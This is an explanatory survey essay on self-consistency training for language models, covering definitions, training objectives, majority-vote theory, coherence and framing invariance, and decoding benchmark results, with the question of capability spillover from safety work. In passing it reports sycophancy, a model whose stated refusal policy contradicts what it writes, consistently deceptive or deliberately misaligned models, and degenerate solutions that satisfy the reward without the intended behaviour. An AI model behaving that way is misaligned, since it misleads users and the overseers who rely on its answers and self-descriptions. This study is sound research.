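# Capabilities spillover from training language models for self-consistency

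## What self-consistency means and why it matters for both safety and capability

A language model is self-consistent when its answers don't contradict one another. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, generates text by sampling from a probability distribution, and most training scores each answer separately. So the same model can answer a question correctly one time and wrongly the next, or drop a correct answer as soon as a user objects. Consistency training is meant to fix this. The term covers any training that targets agreement among the model's own outputs or activations (the internal numbers the network computes on the way to an answer), with no correct answer supplied from outside.

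Safety researchers use consistency training to stop models from flattering users or giving in to manipulative prompts. Researchers who want better reasoning use closely related methods, because having a model settle on its most frequent answer often improves its accuracy. Safety researchers' work on consistency may therefore also speed up the growth in capabilities that worries them.

### One question asked three ways

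*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) includes a pair of prompts about the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, which is 7. One prompt just asks for the divisor. In the other, the user proposes 14 and gives a plausible-sounding reason (dividing 56 by 21 leaves a remainder of 14).

Suppose someone asks a model ten times for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. If it answers 7 every time, it shows *agreement across samples*. If it still answers 7 when the user has suggested 14, it shows *invariance to framing*, because irrelevant wording, here the user's opinion, doesn't change its answer. A model that switches to 14 is sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with the user's stated view even when that view is wrong. *Logical coherence* is the absence of contradictions between answers to related questions. For example, a model that has just answered 7 contradicts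 itself if it then says that 14 divides both 56 and 21.

A model could pass all of these tests and still be wrong every time, by answering 14, then 14 again, then yes. Africa and Mani make the same point about behavior, since a model can be consistently deceptive as easily as consistently helpful. Whether agreement is a sign of correctness depends mainly on whether the right answer was already the model's most likely one.

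*Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reviews work from 2019 to 2025 and finds no agreed definition of consistency, with some of the definitions in use contradicting each other. Under logical consistency it lists, among others, negation (if a statement is true, its denial is false), symmetry (swapping two inputs should not change the verdict) and transitivity (if X implies Y and Y implies Z, then X implies Z). It also separates two ways of measuring consistency, sampling repeatedly from one input and rewording the input. Repeated sampling at a high "temperature", the setting that controls randomness, may make a model look less consistent than it normally is. Many papers also use "self-consistency" for a voting procedure that samples several chains of reasoning and returns the most common final answer. Self-consistency decoding is the clearer name for this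 procedure, which does not change the model's weights.

Inconsistency is common, and average scores hide most of it. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on reworded questions from four benchmarks, after checking that the meaning had survived and with sampling randomness switched off. Each answer was graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, GPT-3.5 scored 52.3% on the original wordings and 52.7% when the researchers used its most common grade across wordings. The two grades differed on 16.5% of the questions, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

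Consistency is also different from skill. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) run an AI agent on the same task many times and score its consistency on that task as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is its success rate. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that always fails gets the maximum score of 1.

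### The general objective

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer a single framework for these cases. They begin from the fact that sycophancy is hard to see one reply at a time. Each reply can look reasonable by itself, and the fault appears only when someone lays the two replies side by side. They therefore propose to score sets of replies:

$$\max_\theta\;\Big[\,\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y_{1:n}\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{1:n})}\big[\phi(x_{1:n},\,y_{1:n})\big]\Big]$$

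Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The model receives $n$ related inputs, $x_{1:n}$, and samples one output for each, $y_{1:n}$, from its distribution $p_\theta$. The consistency function $\phi$ scores the whole set, giving a higher score when the outputs fit together better, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages that score over the outputs the model might produce. $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ is an ordinary training objective, such as the log-probability the model assigns to good example answers. The paper calls it a loss, but this formula maximises it. $\lambda$ sets the weight of consistency relative to the ordinary objective. Training still needs $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, because without it the model could avoid contradicting itself by giving the same evasive answer to every question.

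In many cases $\phi$ takes a simple form:

$$\phi(x_{1:n},y_{1:n})=\mathbb{1}\big[R(x_{1:n})\rightarrow S(y_{1:n})\big]-1$$

This encodes the rule that if the inputs satisfy relation $R$, the outputs must satisfy relation $S$. The bracket equals 1 when the rule holds and 0 when it fails, so $\phi$ is 0 for a consistent set and −1 for a violation. When the inputs do not satisfy $R$, the rule holds automatically, so unrelated questions receive no penalty.

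For invariance to framing, $R$ is "these prompts mean the same but reveal different user preferences" and $S$ is "these answers mean the same". For agreement across samples, $R$ is "these are the same question" and $S$ is "these have the same final answer". For logical coherence, Pres and colleagues use "these statements contradict each other" for $R$ and "these verdicts contradict each other" for $S$. Read literally, this last rule is too strict, because it would penalize a model for correctly rejecting both "the divisor is 14" and "the divisor is 21", which contradict each other but are both false. The rule works when one statement is the exact denial of the other, or when one of them is known to be true, as in their example of a model that has just learned a new fact.

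Training on agreement alone pushes the model towards whichever answer it already favours, right or wrong. If the model answers 7 with probability $p$ and 14 otherwise, two independent samples agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. The slope of this expression is $4p-2$, which is positive when $p$ is above one half and negative below it. The framing rule has a similar weakness, since a model could satisfy it by answering 14 with or without the user's prompting. Some methods prevent this by holding the answer to the plain question fixed and changing only the answer to the framed question.

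According to Pres and colleagues, most earlier work takes a shortcut in which researchers sample sets of answers from the model, discard those that break the rule, and train the model on the rest. The remaining answers are pseudo-labels, training targets that the model produced itself. Africa and Mani instead define the objective as a distance between two views of the same input, which training should reduce. They can measure this distance between internal activations as well as finished text.

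### Answers, and descriptions of answers

The comparisons so far have been between one answer and another, but Pres and colleagues distinguish a second family, which compares a model's behaviour with its own account of that behaviour. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, asked how it handles requests that encourage discrimination, replied that it would not respond to them, but when asked in a separate conversation to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers, it wrote the argument.

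There are two ways to repair a mismatch between a model's stated rule and its behaviour. *Explanation training* changes the rule until it predicts what the model does. In the experiments, it raised a separate auditor model's accuracy at predicting refusals from 36% to 92%. *Behaviour training* changes the behaviour until it matches the rule. It cut the failure rate on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, from 15.0% to 0.5%, with little increase in refusals of harmless requests. Only behaviour training makes the replies safer. After explanation training, a model may accurately state that it will help with discrimination, which makes it easier to monitor but doesn't stop it from helping.

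Pres and colleagues argue from this family that consistency can be both a goal, in the form of coherent behaviour, and a source of training signal for broader abilities. For example, a model can grade its own summaries and then learn to write the ones it graded highly, using agreement between grader and writer as a means to better summaries. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* applies the idea to reasoning. Training a model to prefer its most consistent answers to its inconsistent ones, on problems without an answer key, produced large gains in mathematics.

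The dual-use claim comes from a position paper and is more an argument than a finding. The paper acknowledges that consistency constraints might also lower performance on tasks that reward flexibility, and it describes the balance as an open empirical question. It also discusses safety objections, including the worry that strong pressure for consistency could give a model a stable picture of itself.

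### How developers train and test models

Nearly all the relevant experiments rely on a few standard techniques. One is the *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate reasoning steps, in ordinary language, that leads to the final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that large models would write such steps after seeing a few worked examples. In one illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when it replied directly but correctly answered 9 when it wrote out the steps.

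*Supervised fine-tuning* continues a model's training on example prompts and answers, which makes it more likely to reproduce those answers. In *reinforcement learning with a checkable reward*, the model writes its own attempts rather than copying examples. A program checks each final answer against the known solution (or runs the code against test cases), and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) sampled 16 attempts per question and credited each by how far its reward was above or below the group's average. A majority-vote reward works the same way, except that it checks each attempt against the model's own most common answer instead of a known solution.

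*Pass@1* is the usual score. It is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, which testers estimate by sampling $k$ answers and averaging:

$$\text{pass@1}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i$$

where $p_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is correct and 0 if not. It is worth keeping apart from the score after a vote. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, reinforcement learning took DeepSeek-AI's R1-Zero model from a pass@1 of 15.6% to 77.9%, and voting among its samples then lifted the result to 86.7%. The vote changed nothing in the model. If consistency training raises pass@1, by contrast, every single answer becomes more likely to be right, with no need to pay for extra samples.

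Four benchmarks come up again and again:

- **MMLU**, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, some at school level and some at the level of professional exams. It mostly tests breadth of knowledge.
- **GSM8K**, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced, holds about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic.
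- **MATH-500** is a set of 500 harder mathematics problems, in areas such as algebra and geometry, graded into five levels of difficulty.
- **GPQA** has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which experts wrote so that a web search would not help much. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the human scores: 65% for specialists and 34% for skilled outsiders with web access. GPQA Diamond is the hardest 198 of them.

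The best models now score close to the maximum on these tests. The evaluation company Vals AI no longer runs GPQA Diamond on new releases, and the top score on its page for the benchmark was 95.45% in September 2026. Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, now an old model, scored 94% on both GSM8K and MATH-500. These scores leave almost no room to show a gain from consistency training, so evidence of gains on these tests has to come mainly from smaller and weaker models. It is uncertain how far those results apply to the strongest models.

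### Spillover, elicitation and differential progress

*Capability spillover* is a gain in general ability that results from safety work. If training a model to keep its answer when a user pushes back also helps it solve more GSM8K problems, that improvement is spillover.

*Elicitation* means getting a model to show an ability it already has, rather than giving it a new one. Faghih and colleagues found that a model answered substantially more questions correctly in at least one wording than in every wording, which suggests how much hidden ability there may be. Letting the model paraphrase the question itself closed part of the gap. The "at least one" figure probably overstates the model's ability, because it includes lucky guesses. Pres and colleagues similarly think of consistency training as a constraint on behaviour a model can already produce. Elicited gains can still pose risks, because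 a model that reliably does what it used to manage one time in three is, for most practical purposes, more capable.

*Differential progress* is work that advances safety more than it advances dangerous capabilities. It is hard to judge, partly because a fall in sycophancy and a rise in a mathematics score have no common unit. The judgment also depends on what would have happened otherwise. If AI companies would have trained for the same gain anyway, a safety researcher who gets there first adds little to the danger.

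Does consistency training raise a model's general ability, or does it only make its answers more consistent? If it does raise ability, do the safety benefits still outweigh the risks of a more capable model?

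## Theory: when agreement makes a model more accurate

Whether consistency makes a model more accurate depends on the kind of consistency. Agreement across samples can improve accuracy a lot, but mainly where the model's most common answer is already right. Logical coherence is mathematically guaranteed to improve accuracy, though the guaranteed improvement is small and easy to lose in practice. Invariance to framing can restore accuracy on leading questions to its level on plain ones, but there is no general reason to expect more from it.

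### Majority votes

The oldest result about agreement and accuracy is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. It applies to a group that decides by majority vote between two options, one of them correct, where each voter independently picks the correct one with probability $p$. If $p$ is above one half, a larger group is more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. If $p$ is below one half, a larger group is less likely to be right.

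The same calculation works for repeated samples from a language model. With five samples on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right when at least three of the samples are:

$$P(\text{majority right})=\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}\,p^{\,j}(1-p)^{5-j}$$

For $p=0.6$ the three terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the majority is right 68.3% of the time. For $p=0.4$ it is right only 31.7% of the time.

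Most questions have more than two possible answers, so the correct one can win without getting half the votes. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, proved that the correct option can win a large vote this way as long as it is more likely than each of its rivals. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. Most of its samples are wrong, but over many samples the right answer still gets the most votes.

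The run may have to be quite long. For four options with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, List and Goodin calculated that the correct one wins outright 51% of the time with 11 voters, 77% with 51 and 98% with 301. What matters most is the gap $\delta$ between the two likeliest answers. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, show that with $k$ possible answers and $n$ samples, the chance that the vote misses the model's likeliest answer is at most

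$$(k-1)\,e^{-n\delta^2/2}$$

In the 40-20-20-20 case, this bound guarantees that the vote is at least 95% reliable with 205 samples, and a tighter bound in the same paper lowers that number to 118. The bound depends on the square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the samples needed. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that this dependence is unavoidable in the worst case.

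All of this relies on wrong answers being scattered. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual intuition that many different lines of reasoning lead to the correct answer, while faulty ones lead to different wrong answers. That is plausible for slips in arithmetic, but less so for a tempting mistake, such as giving 14 as the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. If the model answers 14 in 45% of samples and 7 in 40%, 14 will win the vote, and drawing more samples will only make that wrong result more certain.

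Condorcet's theorem also assumes that votes are independent. Human voters share evidence and influence one another, and *Jury theorems* rejects the idea of an infallible crowd for almost all real applications. Samples from one model on one fixed prompt are statistically independent, since each is a random draw. But they all come from the same distribution, so voting removes sampling noise and leaves the model's underlying mistakes in place. With enough samples, a model's voted score on a test is the share of questions on which its most common answer is correct. *CITE* (2026) offers a rule for when to stop sampling, but the rule certifies only that an answer is the model's most common one, not that it is correct.

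More votes can therefore lower a test score. Suppose a model answers half the yes-or-no questions on a test correctly 90% of the time, and the other half 45% of the time. A single sample per question scores 67.5% on average. A vote among five samples scores 69.9%, because accuracy rises more on the easy questions than it falls on the hard ones. With very many samples, the score drops to 50%, because the majority answer is then right on every easy question and wrong on every hard one. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which voted accuracy rose and then fell as the number of samples grew.

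### Training on the vote

A vote costs extra samples every time someone asks a question. Training on the vote is a way to pay that cost once. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work through the mathematics for a majority-vote reward, which is 1 if a response ends in the majority answer and 0 otherwise. Training maximizes this reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, with a number $\beta$ setting the strength of the penalty. The best solution multiplies the probability of every response that ends in the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. A majority answer that had probability $p$ ends up with

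$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)}$$

With $\beta=1$, one full round of training raises the probability of the right answer from 40% to 64% for the model that starts at 40%. If the developer then makes the trained model the new reference and repeats this, the next two rounds raise the probability to 83% and 93%. A single sample is then nearly as good as a vote among many samples from the original model. The original model already favoured the right answer, and training has only made it give that answer more often. If the developer keeps the original model as the reference throughout, the probability stops at 64%.

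He and colleagues prove that with repeated updates of this kind, the probability of the initial majority answer converges to 1, assuming that the majority answer never changes and that every update makes it more likely. The updates also have to stay large enough, because a probability can rise at every step and still level off below 1. The proof applies equally to a wrong answer, so if the initial majority answer were 14, its probability would also converge to 1.

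A small experiment by the same researchers fits this picture. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on 25 mathematics problems one at a time, with a reward based on confidence instead of a vote. The model's top answer changed from wrong to right or the reverse on only 3 problems. On the other 22, training strengthened the answer the model had preferred at the start.

### The sharpening account

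Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, offer a more general explanation of why a model can improve by training on its own outputs. On the face of it this should be impossible, because a model cannot create information that it doesn't contain. Their answer is that the model may contain good responses that are hard to get out. They define *sharpening* as any process that moves a model towards the responses it scores most highly itself:

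$$\hat\pi(x)\approx\arg\max_{y}\; r_{\text{self}}(y\mid x;\pi_{\text{base}})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the original model, $\hat\pi$ is the sharpened one, and $r_{\text{self}}$ is the score the original model assigns to response $y$ on prompt $x$. The theorems use the simplest such score, the log-probability of the whole response.

A model may need training to give its own most likely response, because it writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and choosing the most likely token at each step can miss the most likely complete response. Finding that response is computationally intractable in the worst case, but calculating the probability of an existing response takes little compute. Training can make the most likely response easier to find. In one version, the developer samples many responses to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest probability under the model, and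 fine-tunes the model on it. Once the most likely response has a probability above one half, choosing the most likely token at each step is certain to find it.

The theorems rest on several assumptions. The most important technical one is *coverage*, which means that the original model must already produce its best response reasonably often. Huang and colleagues measure it as

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^\star(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

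where $y^\star(x)$ is the likeliest response to prompt $x$. If that response turns up once in a thousand samples on every prompt, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is 1,000. In the worst case, any method that works only by sampling responses and scoring them needs a number of samples proportional to this figure. The theory also requires *realizability*, meaning that the network must be able to represent the sharpened behaviour at all. The reinforcement learning version they analyse needs a *margin* as well, so that the likeliest response beats every alternative by some minimum ratio.

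None of these conditions guarantees that the most likely response is a good one, so that is a further assumption, and the evidence for it is empirical. Huang and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks and found that picking the most likely of 50 samples often beat ordinary token-by-token decoding. For one model, Phi3.5-Mini, correct solutions to math problems had noticeably higher likelihoods than incorrect ones.

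This theory also doesn't fully match majority voting, because it concerns the most likely single response rather than the most common final answer. Suppose a model gives one wrong solution with a probability of 10%, and thirty different correct solutions with a probability of 2% each. The most likely single response is wrong, but a vote on final answers would favour the correct answer, which has 60% of the probability. Huang and colleagues' theorems therefore support training on votes mostly by analogy, while He and colleagues' result supports it more directly.

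### Logical coherence

Agreement across samples doesn't produce logical coherence, and voting can create contradictions. Suppose a model checks three conditions in each reasoning chain. It accepts each condition in 80% of the chains, and no chain rejects more than one. Then 60% of the chains reject one condition, and 40% accept all three. If the developer takes separate majority votes on each condition and on whether all three hold, the final answers will be that each condition holds but that not all three do.

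Coherence has its own connection to accuracy, which philosophers and statisticians worked out for degrees of belief, or *credences*. A set of credences is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability, so that, for example, the credences in a statement and its denial add up to 1. Bruno de Finetti showed in 1974 that incoherent credences are needlessly inaccurate when squared error is the measure. James Joyce's paper "A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism" (1998) made accuracy the basis of a defence of the probability laws. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved the result for a broad class of measures:

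- For any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has a lower total penalty however the facts turn out.
- For a coherent set, no other set does at least as well in every case.

The measure has to be a *proper* scoring rule, meaning that forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting their real credence. Squared error is proper. Someone who believes a statement with credence 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.2425 for reporting 0.65. Under absolute error, the same exaggeration would lower the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47.

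Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in statement A and 0.5 in its denial, not-A. These add up to 1.2, so they are incoherent. The nearest coherent pair is 0.6 and 0.4. The total squared errors for these and two other coherent pairs are:

| Credence in A | Credence in not-A | Error if A is true | Error if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.62 |
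| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

Moving to 0.6 and 0.4 lowers the error by 0.02 whether A is true or false. If we plot credence in A against credence in not-A, the coherent pairs form a straight line between the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), one of which is the truth. Moving an incoherent pair to the nearest point on the line brings it closer to both corners, and therefore to the truth. Predd and colleagues' proof extends this idea to any number of statements and to other proper scoring rules.

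The pair 0.9 and 0.1 is just as coherent, but it is much less accurate than the original if A is false. Only coherent pairs with a credence in A between about 0.588 and 0.608 beat the original in both cases. So the guarantee applies to a narrow range of repairs, and a model made coherent in some other way may become less accurate.

Training may well miss that range, because it adjusts the model's weights and not the credences themselves. If it could adjust the two credences directly, a penalty on the squared amount by which their sum exceeds 1 would lower both equally and lead to the nearest coherent pair. But a change in the weights may move one credence a lot and the other hardly at all. If only the credence in not-A changes, the model ends up at 0.7 for A and 0.3 for not-A, and its error if A is false rises from 0.74 to 0.98.

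The guarantee is even weaker for plain verdicts of true or false. A model that calls both A and not-A true is right about exactly one of them. If it becomes coherent by changing one verdict, it ends up right about both or wrong about both. Its expected accuracy improves only if it changes the wrong verdict more than half the time. Moving to the nearest coherent credences, 0.5 for each, lowers the squared error but leaves the model without a verdict on either.

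### Invariance to framing

Training for invariance to framing compares a clean prompt, the plain question, with a wrapped prompt, which adds something like a user's mistaken opinion. Pres and colleagues write the target as $f(g(x))=f(x)$, where $f$ is the model, $x$ is the clean prompt and $g(x)$ is the wrapped one.

Suppose a model is right on 80% of clean prompts, but on only 50% of the same questions when the user suggests a wrong answer. If training makes it respond to every wrapped prompt just as it responds to the clean one, its accuracy on wrapped prompts rises to 80%. It goes no higher, because the model copies its mistakes along with its correct answers. If a share $w$ of all prompts contains a misleading cue, overall accuracy rises by

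$$w\,(a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{wrapped}})$$

where $a_{\text{clean}}$ and $a_{\text{wrapped}}$ are the original accuracies on the two kinds of prompt. With one prompt in ten wrapped, the gain in this example is three percentage points. Standard benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K contain only clean prompts, so $w$ is zero there, and so is the expected gain.

Invariance can also lower accuracy when the user is right. If the same model scores 95% when users suggest the correct answer, complete invariance would reduce that to 80%. A user's opinion is sometimes good evidence, though researchers usually treat it as irrelevant wording.

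The 80% ceiling assumes that the clean-prompt answers stay fixed and don't get worse to match the wrapped ones. Better targets could raise the ceiling. If the target were the majority answer to the clean prompt, for example, the training would combine invariance with sharpening, and accuracy on clean prompts might improve too. Copying affects conduct as well as accuracy, because any fault in the clean-prompt behaviour spreads to the wrapped prompts. Africa and Mani examine this problem in deliberately misaligned models.

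### Degenerate solutions

A model can be perfectly consistent and still useless. On a four-option test, a model that always answers C gives the same answer in every sample and is unaffected by misleading cues, but it scores about 25%. A model that assigns a credence of 0.5 to every statement and its denial always satisfies the rule that the two add up to 1, but its credences give the user no information. Researchers call these *degenerate solutions* because they meet the consistency target without producing the behavior it was meant to encourage.

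The majority-vote reward reaches its maximum whenever all the samples agree, so a model that gives the same answer to every question gets the same reward as one that gives the right answer to each. He and colleagues point out that another reward for confidence, the raw probability of a response, favours short responses, because each additional token multiplies that probability by a number no greater than 1.

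The ordinary training objective in Pres and colleagues' formula should discourage the model from giving the same answer to every question, since that answer would usually fit badly. They alternatively suggest adding consistency training at the end, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. That penalty should also discourage a constant answer, but it protects much less against a wrong majority answer, because the original model already preferred that answer.

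### What the experiments should show

If training on agreement only sharpens the model's answer to each question separately, the accuracy of a single sample should rise towards the original model's voted score and stop there. The voted score should barely change, and accuracy should fall on questions where the model's first choice was wrong.

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's results exceed that limit. On MATH-500, the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 47.1% with a single sample and 62.2% with a majority vote among 100. After training on the same questions with a majority-vote reward and no answer key, it scored 83.6% with a single sample. Sharpening each question separately cannot explain the 21 points above the original model's vote. Some of the gain may come from learning the expected answer format. Some may also come from training on one question changing which answer wins on another, since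 all questions share the same weights. The theory sets no limit on this second effect, which makes it the most likely route to a real capability spillover, and its size has to be measured experimentally. Experiments are also needed to explain why accuracy collapses if this training goes on for long enough, as He and colleagues observed.

Training for logical coherence should modestly improve how well a model's probabilities match the facts. It could raise or lower right-or-wrong accuracy, depending on which of two conflicting answers the model keeps. A large gain would suggest that the training did more than remove contradictions, for instance by teaching the model what follows from a fact that the developer had supplied as true.

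Training a model for invariance to framing should raise its accuracy on wrapped prompts towards its accuracy on clean prompts, and leave its scores on ordinary benchmarks about the same. If those benchmark scores rise, the cause is probably something other than invariance, such as sharpening from training on the model's own responses.

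## Decoding experiments: taking a vote among sampled answers

The simplest way to measure the benefit of agreement across samples is to take a vote among a model's answers without changing its weights. In 2022, voting added as much as 24 percentage points to a model's score on an arithmetic test. It now adds little on tests that are easy for models, but still adds roughly 4 to 15 points on hard competition mathematics. Voting lowers accuracy on questions where the model's most common answer is wrong.

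### How the vote works

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced self-consistency decoding at Google. For arithmetic problems, the procedure had four steps:

1. Write a prompt with eight worked examples, each with its reasoning spelled out, and add the new question at the end.
2. Sample 40 responses independently at a moderate temperature (0.7 for PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time).
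3. In each response, find the words "The answer is" and take the first number after them.
4. Return the number that occurs most often.

The alternative was greedy decoding, in which the model writes a single response by picking the most likely token at every step. In one of the paper's examples, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. Greedy decoding subtracted 20 from 60 and gave 40 miles as the distance between the stops. Two sampled responses reached the correct answer of 25, one by subtracting both distances from 60 and the other by first working out that the second stop came at mile 45.

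The sampled responses have to differ for voting to work. When Wang and colleagues replaced random sampling with beam search, which keeps only the most likely continuations, the responses were more alike and the vote was less accurate.

### The original results

Wang and colleagues tested five models without fine-tuning and averaged the voted scores over ten runs. The table gives their results on GSM8K and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts.

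| Model | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, vote of 40 | StrategyQA, greedy | StrategyQA, vote of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1% | 7.3% | 53.3% | 54.9% |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1% | 27.7% | 65.4% | 67.8% |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5% | 74.4% | 75.3% | 81.6% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-001) | 14.6% | 23.4% | 56.7% | 61.7% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% | 73.4% | 79.8% |

UL2-20B, the weakest model, gained least. On a puzzle that asks for the last letters of four words, it scored zero with or without the vote, as one would expect if it almost never produced the right answer. Most of the improvement from voting came from the first 5 or 10 samples. On GSM8K, the share of samples that agreed with the winning answer correlated closely with accuracy, so Wang and colleagues proposed using this share as a measure of the model's confidence.

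These gains are not strictly comparable with those in most later studies, which compare the vote with an average random sample instead of a greedy answer. The two baselines can differ by several points. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions, UL2-20B scored 23.6% with greedy decoding and 19.7% with one random sample.

### Free-form answers

Counting votes requires answers that match exactly, and two summaries of the same document almost never do. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by showing the model its own sampled responses and asking it to pick the most consistent one. On mathematics, this did as well as an ordinary vote. On programming tasks, without running any code, it matched a method that runs the candidate programs and votes on their outputs. It also improved summaries of long documents and answers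 to open-ended questions. However, the model may misjudge which response is the most consistent, an error that counting avoids.

### Weighted votes and early stopping

One refinement is to weight each vote by the model's confidence in that response. Wang and colleagues tried this with PaLM-540B on GSM8K, using length-adjusted probability as the weight, and scored 74.1%, against 74.4% for the plain vote. The model had assigned nearly the same adjusted probability to its right and wrong solutions. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tried seven weighting schemes on eight newer models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote, and the weighted and plain votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time.

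Throwing out low-confidence responses can work better. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, sampled 512 chains of thought per question and kept only the 10% in which the model was most confident near the end. This raised the voted score of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 97.0% to 99.9%. On HMMT 2025, another student competition, the same filter lowered the score from 92.9% to 88.9%, because the model was sometimes most confident in its mistakes. Weighting votes by average confidence without filtering never changed a score by more than 0.4 points, which fits Althoubi's result.

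Early stopping is a more dependable improvement, since it mainly saves money. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) cites Adaptive-Consistency, which stops sampling once the answers converge. The method used up to 7.9 times fewer samples and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy. Fu and colleagues also cut off individual chains when the model's confidence drops too low. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model then needed 124 million tokens for AIME 2025 instead of 401 million, and its score rose from 82.3% to 86.4%.

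### Models that reason at length

Voting might help less with newer models, which write long chains of thought before they answer and often check their own work along the way. Althoubi tested this with Qwen3, an open model family whose reasoning mode users can switch on or off, so both conditions used the same weights. On MATH-500, voting among eight samples raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 84.4% to 89.4% with reasoning off, but only from 94.8% to 96.4% with reasoning on.

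Most of that difference comes from how few errors were left to correct. Althoubi therefore divides the gain by the room for improvement:

$$\frac{a_8-a_1}{1-a_1}$$

where $a_1$ is the accuracy of a single sample and $a_8$ that of the vote. By this measure, the vote removed 31% of Qwen3-8B's errors with reasoning on and 32% with it off. Across all eight models, reasoning and non-reasoning models both averaged 25%. On the other four benchmarks, most of them harder, reasoning models did better, at 16% against 9%. On AIME problems they gained 9.2 points from the vote, and the non-reasoning models gained 4.7.

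Reasoning makes a model's errors more alike, which should hurt voting. Two wrong answers from Qwen3-8B to the same MATH-500 problem matched 38% of the time with reasoning off and 51% of the time with it on. The match rate rose in all ten comparisons, and in nine out of nine when Althoubi looked only at problems that both modes often got wrong. But reasoning also cut, from 37% to 14%, the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Different models' errors are less alike, which is why Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, prefers a vote among several models.

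The number of extra samples per question needed to gain each point has risen in many settings. The last column of this table shows this ratio.

| Model and test | One answer | Vote | Samples | Extra samples per point | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-540B, GSM8K | 56.5% | 74.4% | 40 | 2.2 | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off, MATH-500 | 84.4% | 89.4% | 8 | 1.4 | Althoubi |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on, MATH-500 | 94.8% | 96.4% | 8 | 4.4 | Althoubi |
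| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MATH-500 | 98.0% | 99.6% | 15 | 8.8 | Loo |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 68% | 82% | 512 | 37 | Fu and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 512 | 37 | Fu and colleagues |

These ratios depend heavily on how many samples the researchers drew. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.2 points from the first two extra samples and only 0.4 from the next twelve. *Think in Parallel, Answer as One* (2025) likewise found that the gains from voting level off quickly on AIME 2025, so most of the gain in the last two rows probably needed far fewer than 512 samples. Samples have also become longer. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B wrote about 5,300 tokens per answer with reasoning on and 1,200 with it off. Each point gained therefore took about 23,000 extra tokens per question with reasoning on and 1,700 with it off.

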